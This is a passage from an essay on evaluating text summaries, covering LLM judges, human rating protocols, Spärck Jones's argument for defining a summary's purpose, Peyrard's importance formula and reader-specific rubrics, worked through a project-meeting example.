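Taking the weighted mean assumes that a spread of marks reflects uncertainty about one true value, which is reasonable for fluency. But if a judge model gave X a 5 in half its runs, as if scoring it for Priya, and a 2 in the other half, as if scoring it for the finance director, the mean of 3.5 would be wrong for both.

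Liu, Iter and colleagues checked the scores against SummEval's human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau. Averaged over the four qualities, GPT-4 reached 0.51, compared with 0.19 for ROUGE-1 and 0.23 for BERTScore. Most of this agreement came from the model itself, since GPT-4 reached 0.48 when asked only for a mark from 1 to 5, without definitions or steps. In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the written steps don't always help, but that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings brought them consistently closer to human ratings.

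Small models can now do about as well. In *SLMJury* (2026), scores from Phi-4, a small open model, correlate with the SummEval ratings at 0.62 for coherence, 0.56 for consistency, 0.42 for fluency and 0.48 for relevance, an average of 0.52.

The worry about relevance remains even though GPT-4 agreed with the raters slightly better on relevance (0.55) than on consistency or fluency (both 0.51). The raters and the model were all judging news for no particular reader, and they could easily share an idea of what matters in a news story. Their agreement doesn't show whether the model would mark a summary as Priya would.

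The listed qualities also overlap. The steps that GPT-4 wrote for scoring coherence include checking whether the summary "covers the main topic and key points" of the article. A summary that left out something the model treated as important could therefore lose marks for both coherence and relevance, and the choice of reader would affect both scores.

### Counting errors in a meeting summary

A judge can also score a summary by looking for errors instead of merits. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, do this with MESA, a judge built for meeting summaries. They argue that words like "informativeness" are too vague for a model to apply consistently, and that the usual criteria miss errors typical of meetings, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person. MESA looks for eight types of error. The examples below come from the invented project meeting, and the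 weights are MESA's.

| Error type | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the overspend | 1.1 |
| Hallucination | "The project is £40,000 under budget" | 1.1 |
| Irrelevance | A long passage on recording customer calls | 1.1 |
| Coreference | "Tom must fix the login bug" | 1.0 |
| Structure | The supplier decision appears as the result of the delay | 1.0 |
| Redundancy | The new launch date appears twice | 0.9 |
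| Incoherence | "The launch moves. It is 15% cheaper." | 0.9 |
| Language | "Launch slip two week" | 0.9 |

For each type of error, the model works in three steps. It first lists passages that might contain the error. It then decides whether each is a real error and rates its severity from 0 to 10. Finally, it gives the summary a mark from 0 (no impact) to 5 (very high impact) for that type. With GPT-4o, the three steps detected every type of error more accurately than a single step did. For hallucination, accuracy rose from 71% to 78%, on a measure that gives equal weight to summaries with and without the error.

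MESA has two optional additions. In the first, several copies of the model challenge a draft answer at each step, and another copy merges their comments. In the second, which Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp call self-training, a model compares MESA's marks with human annotators' marks and writes advice that goes into later prompts.

MESA then combines the eight marks. If $s_n$ is the mark for error type *n*, $c_n$ the model's stated confidence in it (from 0 to 1) and $i_n$ the weight in the table, then

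$$\text{impact}=\frac{\sum_n s_n c_n i_n}{\sum_n c_n i_n}\qquad \text{quality}=1+9\times\frac{5-\text{impact}}{5}$$

Suppose the finance director receives summary X, and MESA gives it the worst mark for omission, 5, and 0 for everything else. If the model's confidence is the same for all eight error types, the confidences cancel and the weights add up to 8. The impact is 5 × 1.1 / 8 = 0.69, and the quality is 8.8 out of 10. So a summary can fail completely in the one respect that matters to its reader and still get a high overall score. The separate mark for omission is much more informative, provided that the model is told whose needs to check.

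Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp tested MESA on 170 summaries of academic, business and parliamentary meetings in which four graduate students had marked the errors. Here too, a more negative correlation is better. The full version of MESA, with discussion and one round of self-training, had an average correlation of −0.43 over the eight error types. A version of G-Eval with the same eight definitions averaged −0.24.

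| Correlation between the score and the presence of the error | G-Eval | MESA |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | −0.49 | −0.69 |
| Incoherence | −0.24 | −0.63 |
| Language | −0.21 | −0.52 |
| Structure | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Coreference | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Hallucination | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Omission | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Irrelevance | −0.16 | −0.21 |

Part of MESA's advantage comes from self-training, which gave it feedback on the annotators' marking, while G-Eval had none. Without either addition, MESA did worse than G-Eval on hallucination and irrelevance.

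MESA was weakest on irrelevance and omission, the two error types that depend most on what the reader needs. It did better at reflecting how serious an omission was (−0.58, against −0.24 for G-Eval). On irrelevance, the older reference-based BERTScore beat every version of MESA for both the presence of the error (−0.32) and its severity (−0.44), probably because a reference summary shows what counts as relevant, while a judge with only the transcript has to infer it.

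The students agreed closely with one another about omission, with an alpha of 0.83. They had a detailed handbook, a week of training and regular meetings. People can evidently learn to apply one standard for what a meeting summary should contain, but the finance director may not share the standard in the handbook.

### What raters reward when nobody names a reader

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested what human ratings of summaries measure. The systems they studied are now obsolete, but few studies have compared ways of asking people about summaries so directly. They first built a collection called RoSE (Robust Summarization Evaluation), using a stricter version of the Pyramid method's content units.

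An atomic content unit is one elementary fact from a reference summary, plus the few words needed to make sense of it. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote about 21,800 of these units themselves, which took around 150 hours. Crowd workers then decided, for each unit, whether a system's summary contained it. If $A$ is the set of units from the reference and $A_s$ the units found in the summary *s*, the score is

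$$f=\frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

This rewards long summaries, so there is also a normalised score, which penalises any summary longer than the reference *r*:

$$\tilde f=f\times\exp\!\left(\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

Here |*s*| and |*r*| are lengths in words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For the main news collection, α was 2, so a summary twice as long as its reference kept about 61% of its score.

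The resulting dataset has 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems, covering two collections of news articles and one of chat conversations. Agreement on the yes-or-no question was 0.75, well above the 0.49 among SummEval's crowd workers. Scoring more articles also made small differences between systems easier to detect. When two systems differed by one or two points on ROUGE-1, a study of 100 articles had only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 50% for a study of 500.

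Liu, Fabbri and colleagues then had the same pool of workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 of the news articles using three other protocols. The table compares the four protocols. The last two columns give Pearson correlations between the systems' average scores.

| What the rater has besides the summary | What the rater judges | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with ratings from the article | Correlation with summary length |
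|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How good the summary seems | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| The article | Whether it has all and only the key points | 0.22 | – | 0.88 |
| The reference summary | Whether the two contain similar information | 0.27 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Content units from the reference | Whether each fact is present (normalised score) | 0.75 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Systems that did well on the second protocol did no better than average on the third, although both should measure much the same thing, whether a summary has the right content. The correlations across systems were −0.25 and −0.09. With only 12 systems, these are too close to 0 to show that doing well on one protocol goes with doing badly on the other. For individual summaries, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.08.

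People who had the article gave almost the same ratings as people who had not seen it, and both groups rated longer summaries higher. In a smaller check on four workers, a worker's general taste in summaries predicted their ratings better than other people's readings of the article did. Each worker's ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries.

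For one football story, for example, GPT-3's summary contained three of the nine content units in the reference, and a summary by BRIO, a smaller system trained on news summaries, contained seven. But the workers who had the article gave GPT-3's summary an average score of 4.0 and BRIO's 3.3. Over the whole sample, GPT-3 came first whether or not the workers had the article, and the human-written references came last. Length can't fully explain this, because GPT-3's summaries were on average exactly as long as those of BART, an older system that it beat.

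These results have at least three possible explanations. One, suggested by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, is that the workers' general tastes influenced their judgement of the content. Another is that workers who wanted coverage had a good reason to prefer longer summaries, which usually contain more of the article, and an obviously thin summary looks thin whether or not the reader has the source. The references could also be at fault. In SummEval, experts rated references from the same news collection as less relevant than the articles' first three sentences, so a poor match with a reference isn't strong evidence against a summary.

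The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody told the workers who the summaries were for. Still, people who must pick out "the key points" for an unspecified reader have to rely mostly on their own preferences. The low agreement between workers (0.22) and their consistency with themselves both fit this.

A single score for "overall quality" can reflect raters' general tastes as much as how well a particular summary serves its source or its reader. In the project meeting example, Y has 19 words and X has 12. A rater who likes fuller summaries would prefer Y even if the summary was for Priya. Developers who train a model on such ratings may teach it to satisfy those tastes, which Liu, Fabbri and colleagues feared was already happening with GPT-3.5. They recommended stating exactly what a rating is meant to measure and treating length as a separate quality, since users differ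 in how long a summary they want.

### Newer evidence on overall scores

Recent work limits some of these findings. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long texts, scientific papers and European laws. The workers rated each summary on four qualities and ranked the summaries overall. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

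Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a single overall preference mixes fluent writing with content, and that this is why earlier studies found models equal to people. The separate ratings do show a difference that one number would hide. But their own overall rankings also favoured the human summaries, which beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons, the reverse of the RoSE result. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so these workers can't simply have been rewarding length. Better references are a plausible explanation. So overall ratings don't always favour long or machine-written text, but they seem to depend heavily on the material and the raters.

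Judge models have similar difficulty with length. Cachola and colleagues altered summaries of scientific papers in controlled ways and had two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Prometheus-7B, score them for relevance, consistency, fluency, coherence and informativeness. When a program made a summary longer or shorter without changing its information, most of these scores moved steadily in one direction. The test measured only how regularly the scores moved, so the changes may have been small, and a padded summary arguably deserves a lower relevance score. Other failures are harder to excuse. For example, when the researchers added up to five sentences from unrelated papers, Llama's coherence scores fell reliably but its relevance scores did not.

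They also asked 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, to put questions from their own work to a system that summarised the relevant papers. The volunteers then chose between summaries written for their questions. The judge models' scores and the older metrics both agreed poorly with these choices. Neither judge was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might well detect the unrelated sentences, but it would still need instructions that specified the reader, such as a nurse.

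## Judging a summary by its reader and purpose

For Spärck Jones, specifying the reader was where evaluation had to begin, and she would not have treated it as a detail to add to a judge's instructions. Her argument in *Automatic summarising* (1998) has three steps:

1. What people want a summary for determines what it should contain, along with what the source is like.
2. Anyone who compares a summary with its source, or with a summary written by a person, relies on some view of which content matters. By step 1 that view depends on a purpose, even if nobody has stated it.
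3. An evaluator should therefore establish the purpose first, and preferably test the summary against it directly.

Step 1 is weaker than it may sound, because Spärck Jones claimed only that analyzing the source and purpose narrows the writer's choices. People make summaries for future use, so even a careful analysis doesn't determine a single correct text.

Some recent evidence for this comes from a study by Cachola and colleagues, in which 20 volunteers described their expertise, their research area and what they would use the answers for. Two language models then summarised the same ten abstracts for each question, once with this profile and once without. In the final round of comparisons, the volunteers chose the summary written with their profile in 79 of the 125 cases where they had a preference (63%). When both summaries came from DeepSeek-V3.1, the stronger model, the odds in favour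 of the profiled one were 1.86 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 3.42. Llama-3.3-70B's profiled summaries did much worse. So knowing the reader seems to help a model that can use the information, but the interval only just excludes no effect.

### What the usual comparisons take for granted

Spärck Jones had several objections to judging a summary by comparing it with its source. There is no simple way to check whether the summary has captured the important ideas. A list of those ideas is itself a text, which people will interpret differently and which reflects the biases of whoever wrote it. Manuals tell professional abstracters to check the source to make sure they have the main points, but this assumes they can already recognise main points, which is what the evaluator is trying to define. She thought the same problems affected tests of whether a summary answers questions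 about the source's key content, although these are easier to control.

A good summary may also contain information that the source doesn't. The auditor reading the summary of the project meeting needs to know the year of "17 March" and what Supplier B supplies, but probably nobody at the meeting said either. An evaluator who expects only a shortened transcript would have no reason to credit these additions.

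Spärck Jones objected to comparison with a human summary partly because it is hard to tell whether two texts share the same ideas. Content units and judge models have since made this easier. But the comparison also assumes that the human summary is the best standard available. She cited research on document indexing, where automatic descriptions quite unlike those of human indexers had sometimes worked just as well for finding documents. Even if a reference summary has already proved useful for a purpose, a very different summary might serve it equally well. She accepted both kinds of comparison as rough tools for developing a system, as long as the evaluator took the purpose into account.

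Evaluators who don't state a summary's purpose still assume one, according to Spärck Jones (2001) in *Automatic language and information processing*. Judges who rate a summary simply as "acceptable" take for granted that its readers want a guide to the source and have the same interests, technical background and habits of language as the source's readers. She called such a summary reflective. For a meeting, the people in the room correspond to the source's readers, and they understand in-house names that may baffle an auditor.

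She contrasted summarising with translation, where the idea of a literal translation gives evaluators at least a weak notion of correct output. No text has a natural summary in the same way, because summarising changes the source far more than translating does and can be done in many more ways.

The assumption she described is still in use. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues tell their judge model that key information means the points that "a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential". This is clearer than a definition that names no reader. But the finance director isn't a knowledgeable reader of a discussion about login bugs, and opens the summary for different reasons.

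Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed 15 collections that researchers use to check metrics against human judgement. They found that most, if not all, rate the summary in isolation and ignore its effect on the work it is meant to support. They also argue that one quality may need several definitions. For example, a record of a medical consultation that a doctor finds easy to understand may be incomprehensible to the patient.

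### A formula for importance

Spärck Jones made her argument in words, while Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, defines importance mathematically, with the reader as a variable.

The model treats a text as a set of separate pieces of information, called semantic units, with a share of the text for each. Let $d_i$ be the share of the source devoted to unit *i*, and $s_i$ its share of the summary. The reader's background knowledge, *K*, is another set of shares, in which $k_i$ is high if the reader knows unit *i* well. Each set adds up to 1. Peyrard then defines three quantities, which are in bits if the logarithms are to base 2:

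$$\text{Redundancy}=H_{\max}-H(S),\qquad H(S)=-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$$

$$\text{Relevance}=\sum_i s_i\log d_i\qquad\qquad \text{Informativeness}=-\sum_i s_i\log k_i$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the summary, and $H_{\max}$ is its highest possible value, reached when every possible unit gets the same space. Redundancy therefore rises when a summary repeats the same few units. Relevance is high when the summary concentrates on what was prominent in the source, and informativeness is high when it concentrates on what the reader hardly knows.

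To decide which units to keep, a writer needs a single importance value for each, $f(d_i,k_i)$. Peyrard sets four requirements for it:

- *Informativeness*: if two units are equally prominent in the source, the one the reader knows less well is more important.
- *Relevance*: if the reader knows two units equally well, the more prominent one is more important.
- *Additivity*: the logarithm of the importance is a weighted sum of the logarithms of $d_i$ and $k_i$, plus a constant. This keeps the measure consistent with information theory, where amounts of information add up.
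- *Normalisation*: the importance values add up to 1.

Additivity means that $f$ must be a constant times a power of $d_i$ times a power of $k_i$. The relevance requirement makes the first power positive and the informativeness requirement makes the second negative. Normalisation then fixes the constant, which gives

$$p_i=\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}},\qquad C=\sum_i\frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}},\qquad \alpha,\beta>0$$

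Only additivity rules out the many other functions that rise with $d_i$ and fall with $k_i$, such as $d_i/(1+k_i)$.

The values $p_i$ are targets for the summary. Its score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

$$\theta=-\sum_i s_i\log\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The best possible score is 0, which a summary gets when its shares equal the targets. Apart from a constant, θ equals α times relevance plus β times informativeness minus redundancy.

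### Two readers of the project meeting

In this example, four facts from the project meeting took up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the discussion. A colleague has already told Priya about the launch and the bug. The finance director has seen the accounts and the supplier's quote but knows little about the rest. With α = β = 1, each target is $d_i/k_i$ divided by the sum of all four ratios. Priya's ratios are 1, 0.75, 2 and 1, which add up to 4.75, so her target for the overspend is 2/4.75, or 0.42.

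| Fact | Share of meeting, *d* | Priya's *k* | Priya's target | Finance director's *k* | Finance director's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch delay | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Login bug | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Overspend | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Supplier choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

The targets make it possible to score summaries X (the launch and the bug) and Y (the overspend, the supplier and the launch). If each summary gives its facts equal space, the scores are:

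| Summary | Score for Priya | Score for the finance director |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1.46 | −0.16 |
| Y | −0.33 | −1.70 |

Y wins for Priya and X wins for the finance director, which is the reverse of what the two readers need.

### How many summaries are good

Peyrard's model also gives a measure of how much freedom a writer has. This is the entropy of the targets:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If all four targets were 0.25, the entropy would be 2 bits. The writer would have no reason to prefer any fact, and all six possible two-fact summaries would score the same. If one fact had a target close to 1, the entropy would be close to 0, and every good summary would have to concentrate on that fact. In general, $2^H$ is the number of equally important facts that would leave a writer just as undecided. As a rule, the more facts are similarly important, the more good selections a writer can make,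 though $2^H$ doesn't count those selections directly.

Priya's targets have an entropy of 1.89 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally important facts. The finance director's have 1.44 bits, equivalent to 2.7. Priya's best two-fact summaries pair the overspend with either the launch or the supplier, and both score −0.75. The finance director's best two-fact summary pairs the launch with the bug and scores −0.16, well ahead of the next best at −1.45.

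This entropy describes the choice for one reader at a time. It does not measure how far readers differ, which is the main difficulty with the project meeting. Peyrard suggests that researchers could use the judgements of many users to estimate a generic *K* for what people on average already know. But the average of Priya's and the finance director's *k* is 0.25 for every fact. Because these values are equal, *K* has no effect and the targets are the shares of the meeting (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). Their entropy is an unremarkable 1.85 bits, which does not show that the two readers' own targets are nearly opposite.

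Peyrard tested the model, using single words as the units, on news summaries by the systems in two yearly competitions, 57 in 2008 and 55 in 2009. For general summaries, θ had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with human Pyramid scores, compared with 0.23 for the best older method. For update summaries, where the reader has already seen ten earlier articles, the correlations were 0.211 and 0.205.

These results provide little evidence about *K*. In the general task, *K* gave equal weight to every word of the source, so knowledge couldn't have affected which source words the targets favoured. The update task did use a meaningful *K*, but there the advantage over the best older method was tiny. The experiment also assumed the same reader for every system, so it couldn't show whether the model can distinguish between readers such as Priya and the finance director.

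### New facts and needed facts

The model scored X and Y backwards because it gives higher scores to information that is new to a reader, even if the reader has no use for it. It is reasonable to count a fact for less if Priya has already heard it. But the overspend isn't more useful to her just because she hadn't heard about it, and the finance director can't do much with the login bug.

Changing α and β doesn't solve this. If β is close to 0, what readers know has almost no effect, and both readers get almost the same target. A higher β moves each reader's target further towards what that reader doesn't know. The four requirements include only the source and the reader's knowledge, so nothing that follows from them can represent what a reader needs.

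The informativeness requirement is also doubtful when a summary is meant to refresh the reader's memory. The model accounts for facts the reader has forgotten, since their $k_i$ is low, but someone preparing for a follow-up meeting may also want to confirm what they still remember. A reminder on Thursday that the bug is due on Friday is useful to Priya even though she already knows it.

Peyrard does offer a way to include a reader's interests, through a personalised *K* that gives low values to the units the reader cares about. The same method can represent a question that the summary should answer. If Priya's *k* is (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), her targets become 0.52, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.03, and X beats Y, as it should.

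This works only because somebody has already decided what Priya needs and recorded those needs as gaps in her knowledge. A finance director who has never heard of the launch or the bug would have the same numbers. *K* no longer means knowledge, and it can't represent a reader who knows a fact and also needs it. Priya's $k$ for the bug would have to be high because a colleague has told her about it, and low because she has to fix it.

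Even as a measure of knowledge, *K* is incomplete, because the formula for importance uses only the ratios between *K*'s values. A reader who knows all four facts equally well gets the same targets as a reader who knows none of them. Peyrard's separate measure of how much new information a source offers a reader can distinguish these two cases, but it doesn't affect the choice of facts.

One could separate knowledge from need by adding a third number, $w_i$, for how much the reader needs each fact, and making the target proportional to $d_i w_i/k_i$. Suppose Priya's needs are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The targets are then sensible whether or not she already knows about the launch and the bug. If nobody has told her anything, so that her *k* is equal for all four facts, the targets are again 0.52, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.03. If a colleague has told her about the launch and the bug, her needs and her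 knowledge cancel out and the targets are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two facts she needs still come first, but with less emphasis.

Cachola and colleagues drew a similar distinction from an experiment. They built two scores that used each volunteer's profile to decide which information was relevant, but neither predicted the volunteers' choices. They concluded that a better measure would have to weight information by its importance to the reader and account for what that reader already knows. But a formula can't determine what the reader needs, so someone has to find out what Priya will do with the summary, which is the analysis of purpose that Spärck Jones asked for.

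### What students said they wanted

One way to find out what readers need from a summary is to ask them. Ter Hoeve and colleagues organised their survey of 82 students around Spärck Jones's context factors, with questions about the study material and the summary's purpose and form. Sixty-four students remembered a ready-made summary they had used recently, and about 14 more could imagine one that would have helped. The remaining few said they wouldn't trust such a summary or that they learned by making their own.

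The students' summaries were mostly for people who already knew the subject well. The great majority had, or should have had, headings, diagrams, special formatting or other structure, whereas most summarisation systems at the time produced plain running text. Of those who remembered a summary, 87% suggested improvements when asked how to make it ideal. Many wanted more tables and figures or more examples. Some wanted a summary better suited to them personally. One student would have highlighted what they found difficult, and another, who had used a fellow student's notes, would have "focussed more on some parts and less on others".

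Most of the students also said that their summary covered most of the material, or should have. This may be because of how students use summaries, so it doesn't necessarily support general summaries that suit everybody. Someone revising for an exam doesn't know what the examiner will ask, so leaving out a topic is risky. The auditor needs broad coverage for much the same reason, whereas Priya knows what she is looking for.

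The students who had to imagine a summary ticked an average of 3.33 uses, compared with 2.57 for those who remembered one, and were more likely to want a summary that criticised its source or compared several sources. Existing summaries may fail to meet these wishes. People may also tick more boxes when they imagine a summary because they don't have to give anything up for an extra feature, and the group was very small. The whole survey covers one kind of reader in one country, and it records what people think would help them, which may differ from what does.

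Ter Hoeve and colleagues propose asking judges to imagine a realistic task and compare two summaries on one property at a time. A student might say which summary's style is more useful for replacing a chapter they must learn for an exam. For the project meeting, an engineer could say whether X's or Y's content is more useful for planning the week's work. The question makes the purpose explicit and takes little more effort than an ordinary rating. Its weakness is that judges only imagine the task, so they should have done similar work.

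### When nobody knows who will read it

The main objection to starting from purpose is that writers often don't know who will read a summary, or know that several very different people will. Meeting notes can also reach unintended readers. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports worries that software that records and summarises meetings will preserve remarks that later look incriminating. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, won't discuss anything substantive until such a tool is off, because a conversation between lawyer and client may lose its legal protection if the data goes elsewhere. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Anthropic's Claude. Those documents were not meeting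 notes, but they too reached readers their writer hadn't intended.

If the product from the project meeting failed and a customer sued, the customer's lawyer and the auditor would both want to find Tom's doubt about the test results in the summary. The company might prefer that no summary mentioned it. Listing the possible readers therefore isn't enough to judge a summary, because someone must also decide whose interests it should serve.

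Some summaries may have programs as readers. Spärck Jones warned in 2001 that programs would increasingly pass their output to other programs, with no person in between to notice a mistake. A meeting summary might go straight to software that creates tasks for engineers. That software needs Priya's full name and an exact date, whereas a colleague could ask what "Friday" meant.

Spärck Jones began her reply to the objection with floating situations, such as librarians receiving summaries of book reviews. An unknown reader is still a fact about the purpose, and a reason for broad coverage and full dates. She admitted that many uses and varied audiences, "perhaps far in the future", make evaluation a real challenge, but maintained that the analysis is always necessary because whoever designs the summaries has to choose some strategy for them. She was still calling for evaluation to engage with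 purposes and contexts in her 2007 review.

The reply defends step 2 convincingly, since leaving the reader out of a judge's instructions doesn't make the judgement neutral. It is less helpful for testing a summary when nobody can predict the reader's questions. Telling the writer to cover everything important still leaves the writer to decide what is important. Tom's doubt took a few seconds and got no answer, so a writer short of space could easily drop it from a summary meant to cover the whole meeting.

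An evaluator can deal with part of this by listing the likely readers and judging the summary separately for each. X would pass for Priya and fail for the finance director and the auditor, and anyone who saw the three verdicts would know not to file X as the permanent record. The list will never be complete, but it shows which readers the evaluator considered.

Another possibility is to rely less on the summary. Spärck Jones recommended that researchers begin with situations where summaries are helpful but not vital and where readers can go back to the source. An auditor who has the transcript needs only a line such as "Tom questioned the test results" to find the passage. When ter Hoeve and colleagues surveyed students and asked them to imagine a digital assistant, the students often chose the ability to add detail to a summary or answer questions about it, which would let readers say what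 they need when they need it. Both approaches require the company to keep the transcript, and the professionals who distrust notetakers would often prefer that no transcript existed. If the company deletes it, the auditor has only the summary, which must then include what Tom doubted and the fact that nobody answered him.

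## Writing a rubric for a particular reader

A rubric is one way for a judge who knows what Priya needs to turn that knowledge into a score. Teachers marked essays with rubrics long before people used them with language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the newer uses and ask for criteria that don't depend on one another and that different judges can check with the same result.

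### From the reader to the criteria

The first step is to write the reader profile, and the second is to list the decisions or actions that the summary must support. For two readers of the project meeting, this might give:

| | Priya | Finance director |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Engineer who missed the meeting; knows the in-house names; may not remember the old launch date | Controls the budget; knows the original plan; doesn't follow individual bugs |
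| What the summary must support | Fixing the right bug in time; planning her work up to the launch | Finding £40,000 or cutting costs; checking the supplier contract; updating the forecast |

Each action then becomes a criterion that a judge can check against the text. "Gives the new launch date" works better than "Helps Priya plan her work", which is too vague to use because two judges could easily read it differently. A criterion's points should reflect how much the reader loses if the information is missing. If Priya never hears about the bug, nobody fixes it, so that criterion gets half of her 8 points.

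| Reader | Criterion | Points | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Says that she must fix the login bug by Friday | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| | Gives the new launch date | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | Has at most three sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **8** | **8** | **1** |
| Finance director | Says that the project is £40,000 over budget | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Names the chosen supplier and gives the reason | 3 | 0 | 3 |
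| | Says that the launch is later than planned, as a date or a length of time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **8** | **1** | **8** |

The two rubrics rank X and Y in opposite orders, as the two readers would. MESA's formula gave X a score of 8.8 out of 10 even for the finance director.

Small changes to a criterion's wording can matter as much as the points assigned to it. Y mentions the delay but not the date, so it gets no points for Priya's second criterion. If that criterion read "mentions the change to the launch", Y would get 4 points in total instead of 1. The reader's profile determines which wording is right. "Two weeks" is enough for the finance director, who has the original plan, but not for Priya.

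### Penalties and requirements

Neither rubric yet deducts points for a false statement. Suppose a system adds this sentence to X: "The team will record customer calls." The team discussed this but didn't decide. The new version still has only three sentences and tells Priya everything she needs, so it also scores 8. Adding a criterion worth −4, "reports the call-recording proposal as decided", lowers its score to 4. With the same criterion in the finance director's rubric, adding the sentence to the end of Y lowers Y's score from 8 to 4. The original X and Y keep their scores because neither mentions the proposal.

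It is hard to say how large the penalty should be. "Launch moves to 17 March" on its own also gets 4 points under Priya's rubric, 3 for the date and 1 for being short. Priya would probably still prefer the summary with the false sentence, since it tells her about the bug and call recording isn't her job. But the false sentence might lead the finance director to set money aside for recording equipment, and the auditor might take it as evidence of a decision that nobody made. So the penalty for the same false sentence could reasonably be larger in one reader's rubric than in another's.

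Adding up points also has a weakness, because the launch-only summary gets half marks without mentioning Priya's only task. The rubric's writer can prevent this by making the task a requirement, so that a summary without it fails whatever else it contains. To choose the requirements, the writer can ask whether anything else in the summary could make up for leaving an item out. The finance director, for example, could probably manage without being told about the delay, but not without being told about the overspend.

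Setting a minimum total is a weaker safeguard. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, used one for 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. A response that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit, and one that meets *s* criteria gets

$$\text{credit}=\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

A response that meets 9 of the 30 criteria therefore scores 0 instead of 30%, and one that meets 20 scores 52% instead of 67%. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all criteria but scored only 32.9% under this rule. The minimum is based on answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. Either the physicians wrote tersely or the list of 30 criteria covers more than a competent answer contains.

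This rule stops a few scattered successes from adding up to a respectable score, but it applies regardless of which criteria the response met. In about half the cases, a response could reach the minimum of 10 on general criteria alone, such as clear communication, though only about 1% of the responses that reached the minimum met no case-specific criterion. A short rubric offers less protection against this. If Priya's rubric required any two of its three criteria, the launch-only summary would pass.

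Judge models may also ignore a clear requirement in the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which the rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge model noted that neither response named one, then chose the response that met four of the five criteria. It is safer to have the judge assess each criterion separately and use a program to apply the rule for combining the answers.

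### Yes/no items or graded scales

Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall mark. With an analytic rubric, the grader marks each of several qualities separately, such as coherence, which is scored from 1 to 5 in SummEval. With an atomic rubric, like Priya's, the grader only decides whether the text meets each small requirement.

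Yes/no items seem to produce more consistent results. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health advice, yes/no items agreed with a panel of six experts more closely than holistic scoring did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.787 compared with 0.431 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Physicians and two AI systems handled the same ten simulated consultations, with two actors taking turns as the patient in each. The totals from case-specific rubrics ranked the three almost identically whichever actor took part, with a Kendall correlation of 0.915, while ratings from 1 to 5 on general qualities varied more.

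Neither comparison isolates the effect of the format. *RubricsTree* compared methods that differed in content as well as in the type of answer, and a total over many items is steadier than a single rating. In the consultations, the part of the rubric about physical examination had a correlation of only 0.712.

Yes/no items can't express degrees. "Priya fixes the login bug" leaves out the deadline, so it gets none of the 4 points, although it is much better than not mentioning the task. A scale from 0 to 4 would allow partial credit, but judges would have to agree on what a 2 means. Splitting the criterion into 3 points for the task and 1 for the deadline also allows partial credit and keeps the questions simple. Zhang and colleagues required their rubric writers to put only one requirement in each item. But if Priya couldn't schedule the work without a deadline, the combined criterion would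 describe her need better.

Some qualities don't divide well into yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no lists may miss gradual differences in subjective work such as creative writing. How easily Priya can follow a summary is also a matter of degree, so a graded scale suits it better.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much work it takes to write case-specific rubrics on a large scale. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months.

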